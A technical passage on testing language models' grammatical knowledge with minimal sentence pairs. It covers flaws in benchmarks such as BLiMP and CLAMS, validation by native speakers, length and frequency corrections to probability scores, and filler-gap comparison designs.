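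Implausible sentences are harder to judge. The script that generated BLiMP's sentences produced *Sam ran around some glaciers*, and Warstadt and colleagues accept such sentences because both members of the pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues answer that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast. They cite evidence from Sprouse and colleagues that implausibility can affect judgments even when people choose between two sentences.

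The equations in the previous section support this concern. Hardly anyone means to write about running around glaciers, so a common sentence one slip away from the ungrammatical one could easily shrink the margin. An implausible pair is therefore safe only when no common sentence is that close to the ungrammatical one.

Translated vocabularies make this fault more likely. The older Chinese set CLiMP used a word list translated from English, and Liu and colleagues note that the set is known for unnatural sentences. According to *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021), a drawback of CLiMP's partly automatic generation is that odd sentences may add noise.

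A set can also contain too few different words and sentence patterns. The Russian part of CLAMS, a collection of agreement tests in five languages, has 40,100 grammatical sentences but only 126 distinct tokens. It uses 70 sentence patterns, which appear an average of 573 times each. If a model assigns an odd probability to one of those words, the same failure recurs in hundreds of pairs, and the large number of pairs makes the score look much more precise than it is. RuBLiMP, by contrast, has about 24,600 patterns, which appear an average of fewer than two times each.

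Taktasheva and colleagues also examined the Russian CLAMS pairs by hand. They found that 20% were semantically implausible, 15% did not isolate the grammatical phenomenon, and 5% contained repetitive text that a native speaker would be unlikely to produce. When they tested multilingual models on Russian agreement, accuracy differed by up to 35 percentage points between benchmarks, so a score from only one benchmark could be a poor measure of a model's knowledge of Russian agreement.

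### When simple rules get the answers right

Even a natural, well-matched pair can be a poor test if a model can pass it without using the grammatical rule. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in BLiMP and in Zorro, a similar test with 23 sets of pairs and a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. Their main comparison was BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on about 5 million tokens of such speech.

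They trained two much simpler models on the same text, a 5-gram model of words and a 5-gram model of part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". A 5-gram model uses only sequences of up to five items, so it cannot represent a relation between distant words. They also wrote simple rules for choosing the grammatical sentence without analysing its structure.

| Test | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, tags | Handwritten rules |
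|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.91% | 63.44% | 57.59% | 93.97% |
| BLiMP | 60.72% | 50.72% | 37.93% | 84.35% |

BabyBERTa had the best average of the three trained models on both tests. But at least one of the 5-gram models beat it on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro and on about a third of the 67 sets in BLiMP.

The handwritten rules are often very simple. In one Zorro set that tests syntactic islands, the grammatical sentence always has *the* as its third-to-last word. For BLiMP pairs like *Aaron broke the unicycle* and *Aaron broken the unicycle*, choosing the shorter sentence always works. In two sets that test *ever*, the grammatical sentence is always the one without *ever*, so a model could do well just by assigning the word a low probability.

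Models can use shortcuts to pass agreement tests too. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb, so a model can pass using only how common pairs of neighbouring words are. In the other two sets, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject.

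Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also found that at least one of their two 5-gram models was right on 83.43% of Zorro pairs and 68.32% of BLiMP pairs. They take these high figures as another sign that the pairs test surface properties. This is weak evidence, because if two models each guessed at random, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

The handwritten rules also call for some caution, because the researchers wrote them knowing which sentences were labeled correct. A language model learns from ordinary text without those labels, and nothing in that text would teach it to prefer sentences with *the* in third-last position. The rules show that a high score is possible without grammar, but not that any model got its score that way. The word-based 5-gram model is a better guide to what a model could pick up from text. Its BLiMP average is close to chance, but its scores on individual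 sets vary widely, with 100% on one about pronouns and 11.8% on one about islands. A tester should therefore run a 5-gram model on each set separately and distrust the sets it passes easily.

Test writers usually fix this by making each cue favor the wrong sentence as often as the right one. For some contrasts, BLiMP does this with two sets of pairs that change different words. One set pairs *that chair* with *that chairs*, and the other pairs it with *those chair*. A tendency to assign plural nouns lower probability helps a model on the first set but not on the second. For *ever*, a tester can keep the word in both sentences and change the negative word instead, as Marvin and Linzen did with *No students* and *Most students*.

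Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then tested models on 2,391 pairs from LI-Adger. All the models scored further below people than they do on BLiMP. A model based on three-word sequences did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once the researchers adjusted its scores for length and word frequency. They also compared the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but use different words. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type, and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554. They conclude that the models do not judge sentences as people do.

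Hu and colleagues cite this study as an example of work whose pairs are not tightly controlled, and argue that tests using such pairs can underestimate what models know. In one LI-Adger group, for example, the grammatical *It seems that Melissa is happy* has one more word than the ungrammatical *Melissa seems that is happy*, and an extra word tends to lower a sentence's probability. Their account also predicts the variation within types, because changing the words changes the message.

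The reply weakens the argument from low LI-Adger scores. It doesn't address the objection that shortcuts can inflate scores on BLiMP and Zorro, and a tester can't assume that the two kinds of error cancel out.

### What checks by speakers have found

For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues kept a set of 1,000 pairs only if most of their twenty judges agreed with the label on at least four of the five pairs they sampled. Two sets failed. Five pairs is a small sample, though. If a fifth of the pairs in a set were faulty, and the judges recognised every faulty pair they saw, the set would still pass 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues also sampled five pairs from each template. Their judges agreed with the labels 94.6% of the time overall, but only 85.6% for pairs about reflexive pronouns.

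Taktasheva and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each contrast and asked 20 linguistics students whether each pair was plausible and differed only in the intended feature. The students went through training first, and the researchers mixed in pairs with known answers to check their work. The students judged that 94.35% of the pairs met both criteria, but only 78% did among pairs testing the case that follows a noun made from a verb (like *approval* from *approve*).

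In one contrast, the script replaces a negative word such as "never" with an indefinite one such as "ever". The students judged only 80% of these pairs sound, but crowd workers asked to pick the grammatical sentence got 100% right. People can easily choose the better sentence in a pair that has a second error or an absurd meaning, so a high human score doesn't show that the pairs isolate one rule.

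Faulty pairs don't explain every low score. The smaller version of mGPT, a multilingual model, got 3.9% on this contrast. If a fifth of the pairs were faulty, they could account for only about a fifth of its failures.

In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) produced 1,448 pairs from templates and word lists, and combined a human check with a rule for removing items. Two native speakers separately judged 368 of the pairs without seeing the answers, and could mark both sentences as acceptable. They agreed on 98.1% of these pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.963.

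The researchers counted a pair as defective only if both judges disagreed with the label. This happened for four pairs, or 1.1%, all of which contrasted the same two words for "probably". The judges thought both words were correct but differed in nuance. Following a rule they had set in advance, the researchers removed the whole group, which left 1,444 pairs.

The 1.1% is a favourable estimate. One of the judges disagreed with the label on 3% of the pairs, and both judges helped write the paper, so they knew what the set was meant to test. The labels also follow published standards for correct Ukrainian, and some of the "wrong" forms are more common in everyday use than the "right" ones. A model may score low on those pairs because it has learned how people speak.

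### A procedure for validating a new set

Checking for the faults above requires different questions, so one round of choosing the better sentence is not enough. A tester can combine the checks as follows.

1. Write down the rule for removing items before collecting any judgments. Apply it to whole templates, since a fault in one pair usually affects others from the same template. For example, drop or rewrite any template in which more than one sampled pair in ten is faulty.

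2. Draw at least 50 pairs at random from each template, and check a small handwritten set in full. If a tenth of a template's pairs are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain at least one of them 99% of the time, and a sample of five only 41% of the time.

3. Recruit native speakers who did not help write the pairs. Hide the labels, shuffle the order of the two sentences, and include some obvious items to catch people who aren't paying attention.

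4. Ask several speakers which sentence in each pair sounds better, and let them answer "both are fine" or "neither is fine". Without these options, a speaker who sees a second reading has to guess.

5. Have other speakers rate the grammatical sentences one at a time for naturalness. This finds implausible sentences that a comparison within the pair would miss.

6. Ask two trained linguists, working separately, whether each sampled pair differs only in the intended contrast. They should discuss disagreements after recording their answers, and the tester should keep the original answers for calculating agreement.

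7. Report the results for each template, including majority agreement, individual agreement and the share of faulty pairs. After rewriting a template, draw a fresh sample and repeat the checks. Finish all of this before scoring any model, so that the scores cannot influence which pairs stay in.

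## Choosing what to score and how to adjust for length

Once the pairs are ready, the tester has to give each sentence a numerical score. There are several ways to do this, and a model can pass a pair under one and fail it under another.

### Whole sentences and critical regions

Whole-sentence scoring doesn't require the tester to decide where the error is, so it works even for pairs like *Which bikes is John fixing?* and *Which is John fixing bikes?*, which differ in word order and not in any single word. The whole-sentence log-probability is also the quantity that Hu and colleagues describe in their account of messages and errors.

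Whole-sentence scoring can fail a model that got the grammar right, because it also counts the words after the error. Suppose the correct verb form is 4 bits more probable than the wrong one, but the next word is 5 bits more probable after the wrong form. The whole-sentence margin is then −1 bit, so the model fails. Scoring only the critical region, here the verb, gives a margin of 4 bits.

If the scored region ends too early, it misses the error. *The journalist interviewed* can begin a grammatical sentence in English or Chinese, and it becomes ungrammatical only when the sentence stops there. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* therefore measures surprisal at the full stop, which should be higher after *interviewed* than after *interviewed the scientist*. This also helps with length, because the grammatical sentence's extra noun phrase would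 lower its whole-sentence score, while the full stop is the same in both sentences.

Researchers also have to decide whether to score the first token. Some models were trained without a beginning-of-text marker, so they give no usable probability for that token. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) leave it out when they score Pythia, a family of open models. *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here* differ only in their first word, so leaving it out removes that word's own probability from the comparison and keeps only its effect on the probabilities of the words that follow.

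### One context or two

Region scoring has two designs, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls "one-prefix" and "two-prefix" and describes as alternatives to whole-sentence scoring. In the one-prefix design, the tester gives the model a single context and compares two continuations, such as *are* and *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*. In the two-prefix design, the tester keeps the continuation and changes the context.

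When both sentences in a pair share the same context, the probability of everything before the critical word cancels exactly. If the critical word is also the last word, scoring the critical region gives the same margin as scoring the whole sentence, as Niu and Penn (2020) point out in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling* for Marvin and Linzen's reflexive pronouns. The continuations still differ in frequency and sometimes in number of tokens. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) counted about 2.06 billion uses of *is* and 0.82 billion of *are* in their models' training text, which gives *is* a 1.3-bit advantage from frequency alone. Early in training, their models gave *is* the higher probability almost regardless of the subject, so they did very well on singular subjects and very badly on plural ones. A test with only singular subjects would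 have overestimated their knowledge of agreement.

Scoring the same word in two contexts keeps its frequency and tokens the same in both sentences. Niu and Penn describe a 2020 experiment that used this design because *himself*, *herself* and *themselves* differ in frequency. It compared the probability of *herself* in sentences such as *The girl said that the mother saw herself* and *The girl said that the mothers saw herself*.

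The contexts now have different probabilities of their own, and these have to stay out of the score. For a context *c* and a region *r*,

log P(c, r) = log P(c) + log P(r | c)

As an invented example, suppose *No students have* has a surprisal of 20 bits and *Most students have* has 15, while *ever* has 6 bits after the first and 10 after the second. The totals through *ever* are 26 and 25 bits, so the ungrammatical string is more probable. The surprisal of *ever* alone is 4 bits lower in the grammatical string. The 5-bit difference between the two contexts is unrelated to whether *ever* is allowed.

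Region scoring leaves out the probability of the context, but the context can still affect the score of the region. For example, the topic of the context can make a word more likely. The difference-in-differences comparisons in the next section are meant to control for effects like this.

One of the Mandarin test suites combines both designs. Chinese requires a classifier between a number and a noun, and the classifier for songs differs from the one for albums. Each item crosses the two classifiers with the two nouns, making four sentences. Of the four comparisons, two change only the classifier and two change only the noun. The researchers checked that the two nouns were about equally frequent, which matters only when the noun changes.

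### Sums, means and the number of tokens

Because extra tokens usually lower a string's probability, many testers apply length normalisation and compare the means:

mean(s) = log P(s) / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens. Perplexity falls as this mean rises, so choosing the sentence with the higher mean is the same as choosing the one with the lower perplexity.

The sum and the mean can rank a pair differently. For example, a grammatical sentence might have a log-probability of −30 over 10 tokens, and its ungrammatical partner −28 over 9. The ungrammatical sentence has the higher sum, but the grammatical one has the higher mean, at −3.00 against −3.11, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.1 against 22.4.

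Suppose the shorter sentence has a total surprisal of *T* over *n* tokens, and the longer one has one more token and a total of *T* + *x*. The longer sentence has the better mean if

(T + x) / (n + 1) < T / n, which is true exactly when x < T / n

So an additional token improves the mean whenever it adds less surprisal than the shorter sentence's average, as in the example, where it adds 2 and the average is 3.11. When sentences are scored by the sum, any positive *x* counts against the longer sentence.

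Hu and colleagues' account supports using the sum, because the message no longer cancels if the tester first divides the two log-probabilities by different token counts. In the first section's example, *The author laughs* had 25 bits of surprisal over 4 tokens and *The author laugh* had 30. If a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) split *laugh* in two without changing its total surprisal, the means would be 6.25 and 6.00 bits and the model would fail. With the rarer noun *farrier* in place of *author*, the means would be 8.25 and 7.60 bits, so the model would fail by more. The sums differ by 5 bits with either noun.

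The sum itself seems to depend slightly on the tokeniser. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that representing the same characters as two tokens instead of one reliably lowers their log-probability, which puts words that the tokeniser splits at a small disadvantage. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) argues that different tokenisations only divide up a sentence's log-probability differently and leave the total unchanged, whereas dividing by the token count makes scores strongly dependent on the tokeniser. The claim about the total is true of an ideal probability distribution over strings, but trained models depart from that ideal.

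Dividing by length doesn't remove that disadvantage cleanly. The tokeniser in *Under the Influence* splits *only* into *on* and *ly* but keeps *even* whole, so a per-token comparison of the two words partly reflects how each was split. In the same paper's tests of words like *ever*, the word that makes them grammatical also makes the sentence longer, and a control model that should have failed the tests passed them once its scores were divided by length.

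Subject-verb agreement shows the problem most clearly. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett tested, *admire* is one token and *admires* is two. Suppose that after a plural subject, *admire* has a surprisal of 8 bits, while *admires* has 14 for its first token and 1 for its second, which is easy to predict from the first. The total is 7 bits lower for *admire*, the correct form, but the mean per token is lower for *admires*, at 7.5 bits. In these models, after the early stages of training, the two-token singular always had a lower mean surprisal than the one-token plural, whatever the subject was. Such a model, when scored by the mean, gets every singular subject right and every plural subject wrong, so it scores 50% on a balanced set.

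Michaelov and Arnett conclude that averaging over-corrects here. They use sums in their main analysis and report single-token and multi-token verbs separately. This helps because sums have the opposite bias. Early in training, the summed scores favoured the one-token plural.

### How much of a benchmark depends on this

Matching the number of words does not guarantee the same number of tokens. In *Minimal-pair Paradigmデータセットにおけるトークン長バイアスの分析と改善*, Ueda, Mita and Komachi found that unequal token counts caused a bias across languages and datasets, which they reduced by matching the counts. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, the published version of their work on ZhoBLiMP, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found unequal counts in 14% of the pairs in BLiMP, 20% in a Dutch set and 56% in a Japanese set. The share in their own Chinese set was 30%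 to 40%, depending on the tokeniser.

They divided the Chinese pairs by which sentence was longer and scored a model with 160 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They also tried a compromise between the sum and the mean, which divides by a power of the length:

score(s) = log P(s) / n^α

With α = 0 this is the sum, and with α = 1 it is the mean.

| Score | Same length | Grammatical sentence longer | Grammatical sentence shorter |
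|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.2% | 60.8% | 95.6% |
| Mean | 88.2% | 96.8% | 66.2% |
| α = 0.5 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 87.6% |

Switching from the sum to the mean moves accuracy by about 30 points in each group of unequal pairs, but in opposite directions, so overall accuracy changes little. Averaged over versions of the model with three different tokenisers, overall accuracy was 83.4% with the sum, 82.6% with the mean and 85.3% with α = 0.5. The choice of score could still make the results for individual constructions very inaccurate.

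Liu and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for their test set because it brings accuracy on pairs of unequal length close to accuracy on pairs of equal length. This assumes that the groups should be equally hard, but they contain different constructions, and a construction that removes words, such as ellipsis, may really be harder. The best α was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the Chinese test set, between 0.2 and 0.4 for BLiMP, and 1 for the Dutch test set.

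In the example with −30 and −28, the ungrammatical sentence scores higher at α = 0.5, and the grammatical one scores higher at any α above about 0.65. Choosing α after seeing the accuracy therefore lets a researcher choose the result. Dropping pairs with unequal token counts avoids this, but it also removes whole constructions, and a pair with equal counts under one tokeniser may have unequal counts under another.

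### Adjusting for word frequency

Rare words lower a sentence's probability without making it any less grammatical. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both frequency and length:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log P_u(s)) / n

P_u(s) is the sentence's unigram probability, the product of its tokens' frequencies regardless of context. In the earlier example, the model gave *farrier* a log probability 8 bits lower than *author*. If *farrier* is also 2⁸ times rarer overall, both the model and unigram log probabilities of its sentence drop by 8 bits, and the two sentences get the same SLOR.

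SLOR assumes that frequency and length need the same correction in every model. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced this assumption with two adjustable numbers, in a score they call MORCELA:

MORCELA(s) = (log P(s) − β log P_u(s) + γ) / n

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. They estimated β and γ separately for each model by regression on human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The models were Pythia and Meta's OPT, with 14 million to 30 billion parameters. They then checked how well the scores correlated with ratings of sentences left out of the regression.

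MORCELA scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than SLOR scores did for every model. The largest gains in correlation were 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over raw log-probability. The ceiling was 0.86, the correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the human raters.

The fitted β was always below 1, so SLOR corrects too much for frequency. The fitted γ was always positive, so dividing by the number of tokens also corrects too much for length. Adding γ/n partly offsets this by raising the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. If we ignore frequency and set γ to 10, the sentences with log probabilities of −30 over 10 tokens and −28 over 9 tokens both score −2.

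Larger models needed a smaller β, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to their better use of context. For example, the name of a chemical is rare in general but common in an article about that chemical, and larger models were better at predicting rare tokens where they occurred. When a model already gives a rare word a high probability in context, its score needs less correction for the word's rarity.

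These results concern ratings of single sentences. When the two sentences in a pair have the same words and the same number of tokens, the frequency and length terms cancel, so SLOR and MORCELA rank them as summed log probability does. The terms matter when the critical words differ. In Michaelov and Arnett's counts, *know* is about 12 times as frequent as *knows*. Before dividing by length, SLOR would therefore add 3.6 bits to the margin of an item with a singular subject, where *knows* is correct, and subtract 3.6 bits from one with a plural subject. But *know* is presumably frequent largely because of phrases such as *I know* and *to know*, which are irrelevant after *The athlete*, so the full correction is probably too large here too.

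MORCELA's settings don't carry over from one model to another. Liu and colleagues fitted it to their three Chinese tokenisers and got β values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. It had the highest overall accuracy of the scores they compared, 86.2%, but they chose its settings separately for each model, which gives it an advantage over scores with no settings to adjust.

### The Ukrainian results

Babarytskyi and colleagues scored their 1,444 Ukrainian pairs with both the sum and the mean, using 19 open models. They also asked the models directly which sentence was correct, and a later section covers the answers. The figures below are averages across the 19 models.

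| Contrast | Pairs | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (control) | 300 | 0.951 | 0.886 |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 0.869 | 0.822 |
| Numeral and noun | 300 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
| Case after a verb | 60 | 0.768 | 0.664 |
| Borrowings from Russian | 184 | 0.773 | 0.649 |
| Vocative | 300 | 0.153 | 0.323 |

The vocative is the form of a name used to address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires it in *Olezhe, zaidy* ("Oleh, come in"). In about six out of seven cases, the models gave a higher probability to the sentence with the ordinary form of the name, as in *Oleh, zaidy*. Their accuracy of 0.153 is far below chance, so their preference wasn't random.

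Vocative forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer, which tends to lower their summed log probability. Dividing the sum by length doubles accuracy on the vocative contrast, but accuracy there remains well below 0.5. The division also lowers accuracy on every other contrast, including the control.

Lapa, a version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that its developers trained further on Ukrainian text, did far better than the other models, scoring 0.950 on the vocative with the mean. Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that the extra tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a measurement artefact would lower every model's score equally.

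The conclusion is right, but 0.950 overstates the evidence for it. Lapa scored only 0.560 with the sum, and part of the difference comes from the advantage that the mean gives longer forms. The summed scores are cleaner evidence because they don't include that advantage. The original Gemma model scored 0.267 with the sum on the same pairs. If both models split the names the same way, the number of tokens can't explain Lapa's improvement, so the further training must have changed how probable the vocative is. Both models were right every time on the control.

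The choice of model version can matter as much as the choice of formula. Among the multilingual models, those with only basic training averaged 0.702 on the summed score over all pairs, while those further trained to follow instructions averaged 0.672. Of the six models tested in both versions, five did worse after instruction training.

When they ran the three 12-billion-parameter models in a low-precision number format, every log-probability came back as "not a number". A script that didn't check for this would have recorded 1,444 wrong answers for each model.

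### Masked models

With masked models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens doesn't give the probability of the sentence, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes, because each one already depends on all the other words. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposes as a basis for ranking sentences. The tester hides one token at a time, looks up the log-probability of the hidden token given all the rest, and adds up the results:

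PLL(s) = Σ log P(wₜ | all tokens of s except wₜ)

A grammatical error affects this sum in more than one place. In *The author laugh*, the noun and the verb are each improbable given the other. Words shared by both sentences can therefore contribute to the margin even if they come before the error, so a critical region doesn't isolate the error as it does in a left-to-right model.

Another problem is that a word split into several tokens gets a high score even when it is unexpected in the sentence. BERT's tokeniser, for example, splits *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*, and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this inflation reversed the usual effect of length in a set of simple sentences, so that sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores.

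Their correction hides the target token together with any later tokens of the same word. To score *so* in *souvenir*, the tester hides all three pieces (*so*, *uven* and *ir*), so the model has to predict *so* from the rest of the sentence. To score *uven*, the tester shows *so* and hides *uven* and *ir*. They also tried hiding the whole word each time, but this penalised rare words too heavily because the model had to guess the later pieces without seeing the earlier ones.

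On BLiMP, the correction raised the accuracy of all four models tested, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The base version of BERT rose from 84.2% to 84.7%, but fell to 83.1% when the whole word was hidden. The changes are small, presumably because paired sentences share most of their words, so much of the inflation cancels. The correction should matter more for contrasts where the tokeniser splits only one of the two critical words.

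### Text before the sentence

Testers usually score each sentence on its own, but language models learn from long stretches of text. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, put up to 1,000 tokens of other text in front of both sentences in a pair and compared the probabilities again. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, mostly on BLiMP.

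Unrelated Wikipedia passages made no significant difference to accuracy, however long they were. Grammatical sentences from the same BLiMP set as the test pair raised it by up to 20 points. Ungrammatical sentences from the same set, which all contained the same kind of error, lowered it drastically. The largest OPT model lost more than 70 points once the context exceeded about 700 tokens. It lost at most 20 points when the ungrammatical sentences came from other sets.

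A drop of 70 points takes a model far below chance, which means it assigned the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability in most pairs. On Hu and colleagues' account, a text that repeats one error is good evidence that the writer will make it again, so the penalty for that error shrinks or reverses. The result is therefore compatible with the model knowing the standard rule, but it shows that a pair's margin depends on what the model has just processed. Similarity in vocabulary and sentence structure, as measured by Sinha and colleagues, explained little of the effect.

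A tester should therefore start each sentence from an empty context. If a script feeds in the test items one after another, the earlier items become context for the later ones, and sentences of this kind had the largest effects. However, later experiments in English and Chinese found that placing both sentences in the same fixed template before comparing their probabilities gave higher accuracy than comparing the bare sentences. A template is therefore another scoring choice that the tester has to fix in advance.

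Context also changes human judgments, though much less. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, asked people to rate 250 sentences on a four-point scale, alone or after three other sentences. With context, the worst sentences gained 0.45 points on average and the best lost 0.08. Ratings shifted this way even when the preceding sentences came from an unrelated article, so Lau and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the effort of processing more text. Relevant context also raised ratings generally. A tester who compares margins with ratings should give people and models the same amount of context.

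### Fixing the score in advance

The tester can make these choices before computing any probabilities. The tester only needs to run each model's tokeniser over the pairs and count the tokens first, which does not reveal which pairs the model will pass. The form of the pair then determines which score to use as the main one.

| Form of the pair | Main score |
|---|---|
| Two contexts followed by the same critical words | Sum over the critical words |
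| One context followed by two different words | Sum over all tokens of each word |
| Words added, removed or reordered, with no matching region | Sum over the whole sentence |
| Any pair, with a masked model | Kauf and Ivanova's corrected pseudo-log-likelihood |

The sum is the default because the message's contribution still cancels when the token counts differ. The tester should name the mean as a second score in advance and report both scores separately for pairs with equal token counts, pairs with a longer grammatical sentence and pairs with a shorter one. If the sum and the mean support opposite conclusions about a contrast, the tester should rely on the equal-length pairs, and needs to write more if there are too few. The tester has to set any adjustable number, such as α, β or γ, on different data from the pairs used to report accuracy.

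## Comparing probabilities across experimental conditions

To test whether an attractor makes agreement harder, a researcher has to compare sentences with and without one. Comparing their raw probabilities or perplexities does not answer the question.

### Why raw scores do not compare

Adding an attractor to *The author laughs* and *The author laugh* from the first section gives *The author near the senators laughs* and *The author near the senators laugh*. The numbers in this example are again invented.

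| | Without attractor | With attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including the full stop | 4 | 7 |
| Log-probability, grammatical sentence (bits) | −25 | −42 |
| Log-probability, ungrammatical sentence (bits) | −30 | −45 |
| Perplexity, grammatical sentence | 76 | 64 |
| Margin (bits) | 5 | 3 |

The grammatical sentence with the attractor has a log-probability 17 bits lower than the one without it, but it also has a lower perplexity. Neither difference has much to do with agreement. If *near the senators* has a surprisal of 16 bits, those three words account for nearly the whole drop in log-probability, and they lower the perplexity because they are slightly more predictable than the average word in the short sentence. Only the margins between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences bear on agreement, and they suggest that the attractor weakened the preference for the correct verb by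 2 bits.

Length normalisation would not fix this, because conditions also differ in their words, their plausibility and the frequency of their constructions. English speakers rarely put an object at the front of a statement, as in *This robot, the student made*, so a model should give such sentences a low probability even if it has fully learned their grammar. Hu and colleagues argue that comparing raw log-probabilities across two conditions mostly compares the conditions' messages.

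Perplexity also depends on how a model's tokeniser splits the sentence. Suppose two models both give a sentence 30 bits of surprisal, but one tokeniser splits it into five tokens and the other into six. The perplexities are 2⁶ = 64 and 2⁵ = 32, although the models assign the sentence the same probability. Dividing total surprisal by the number of characters removes this difference, because the character count is the same for both models. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, where they trained models on different collections of text, each with its own tokeniser. They tried five vocabulary sizes and chose the one that made the tokenisers compress their texts most evenly.

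Pair accuracies from different models are safer to compare, because each model's probabilities are set only against its own.

### Three claims and their requirements

A tester who has probabilities from two conditions, A and B, might want to claim any of the following.

| Claim | What to compare | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the grammatical sentence | The two sentences in each pair | The message within the pair |
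| The preference is larger in A than in B | The margin in A and the margin in B | The grammatical contrast and the critical words across conditions |
| The model finds A easier than B | Surprisal at the same words in A and B | The measured words and, as far as possible, the topic |

The claim about a larger preference is the easiest to get wrong, because researchers often support it with accuracies instead of margins. Suppose an attractor reduces every margin by 2 bits. Accuracy stays at 100% if all the margins were originally 5 bits, but falls from 100% to 0% if they were all 1 bit. The attractor has the same effect on the probabilities in both cases, so a tester should report the average change in the margin as well as the accuracies.

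The same nouns and verbs should appear in both conditions, so that the tester can subtract one margin from the other item by item. A filter that drops more items from one condition than from the other breaks this matching. The tester should use log probabilities, because differences between raw probabilities depend on how common the words are. A word that is half as common as another tends to have half the probability wherever it appears, which lowers every log probability by the same 1 bit, and this shift cancels in the subtraction.

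"Easier" can mean that the model gets more pairs right, which is a claim about margins, or that the text is more predictable to the model, which the tester must check by comparing surprisal at identical words, such as *laughs* with and without the attractor. Lower surprisal at *laughs* doesn't show better grammar, because the same context might have made *laugh* more predictable too. It also doesn't translate directly into less effort for human readers. Surprisal correlates with how hard people find a text to process, but *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) points to evidence that it fails to predict the size of the difficulty in some complex sentences.

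### Fillers and gaps

Researchers who study questions and relative clauses use a design that makes these comparisons explicit. In *I know who you talked with yesterday*, the word *who* is a filler, a phrase that has moved to the front of its clause. The place after *with* where English would normally put the object is the gap. In simple sentences a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler, so crossing the two gives four sentences, two of them grammatical. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, illustrate the design with these:

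| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Filler** | *I know who you talked with yesterday* | *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday* (ungrammatical) |
| **No filler** | *I know that you talked with yesterday* (ungrammatical) | *I know that you talked with Mary yesterday* |

Neither *who* nor the gap is ungrammatical on its own. A model that always gave higher probability to sentences with *who*, or to shorter sentences, would get only half of the table right.

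In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), Wilcox, Levy and colleagues looked for cases where a filler makes a later gap less surprising. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) defines the "filler effect" as the change in surprisal between two sentences that differ only in the filler. The effect should be negative at a word that reveals a gap, such as *yesterday* directly after *with*, and positive at a word that fills the position, such as *Mary*. It should be zero inside an island, where grammar forbids a gap with or without a filler.

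### The direct margin and the difference-in-differences

The four sentences allow two tests. The direct margin uses only the contexts with a filler:

direct margin = S(word that fills the gap | filler) − S(word that reveals the gap | filler)

Here S is surprisal. A positive value means that the model gives the grammatical continuation the higher probability. The difference-in-differences subtracts the same quantity for the contexts without a filler:

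difference-in-differences = direct margin − [S(word that fills the gap | no filler) − S(word that reveals the gap | no filler)]

Take the beginnings *I know who John is going to annoy …* and *I know that John is going to annoy …*. After *who*, the next word can be *soon* but not *you*. After *that*, it can be *you* but not *soon*. Suppose a model gives these surprisals, in bits:

| Context | *you* | *soon* | *you* minus *soon* |
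|---|---|---|---|
| *who* | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| *that* | 4 | 11 | −7 |

The model fails on the direct margin, which is −2, because after *who* it gives the ungrammatical *you* four times the probability of the grammatical *soon*. It passes on the difference-in-differences, which is −2 − (−7) = +5. After *that*, *you* is 128 times as probable as *soon*. The filler therefore shifts the odds 32-fold towards *soon*, but *you* remains more probable.

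A model that fails on the direct margin does not prefer the grammatical continuation. It can still pass on the difference-in-differences, which tests only whether its preference for the gap is stronger where grammar requires one. A tester who reports only the difference-in-differences therefore cannot claim that the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

Splitting surprisal into parts shows why the tests disagree. Write the surprisal of a word *w* in a context *c* as

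S(w | c) = f(w) + h(c) + i(w, c)

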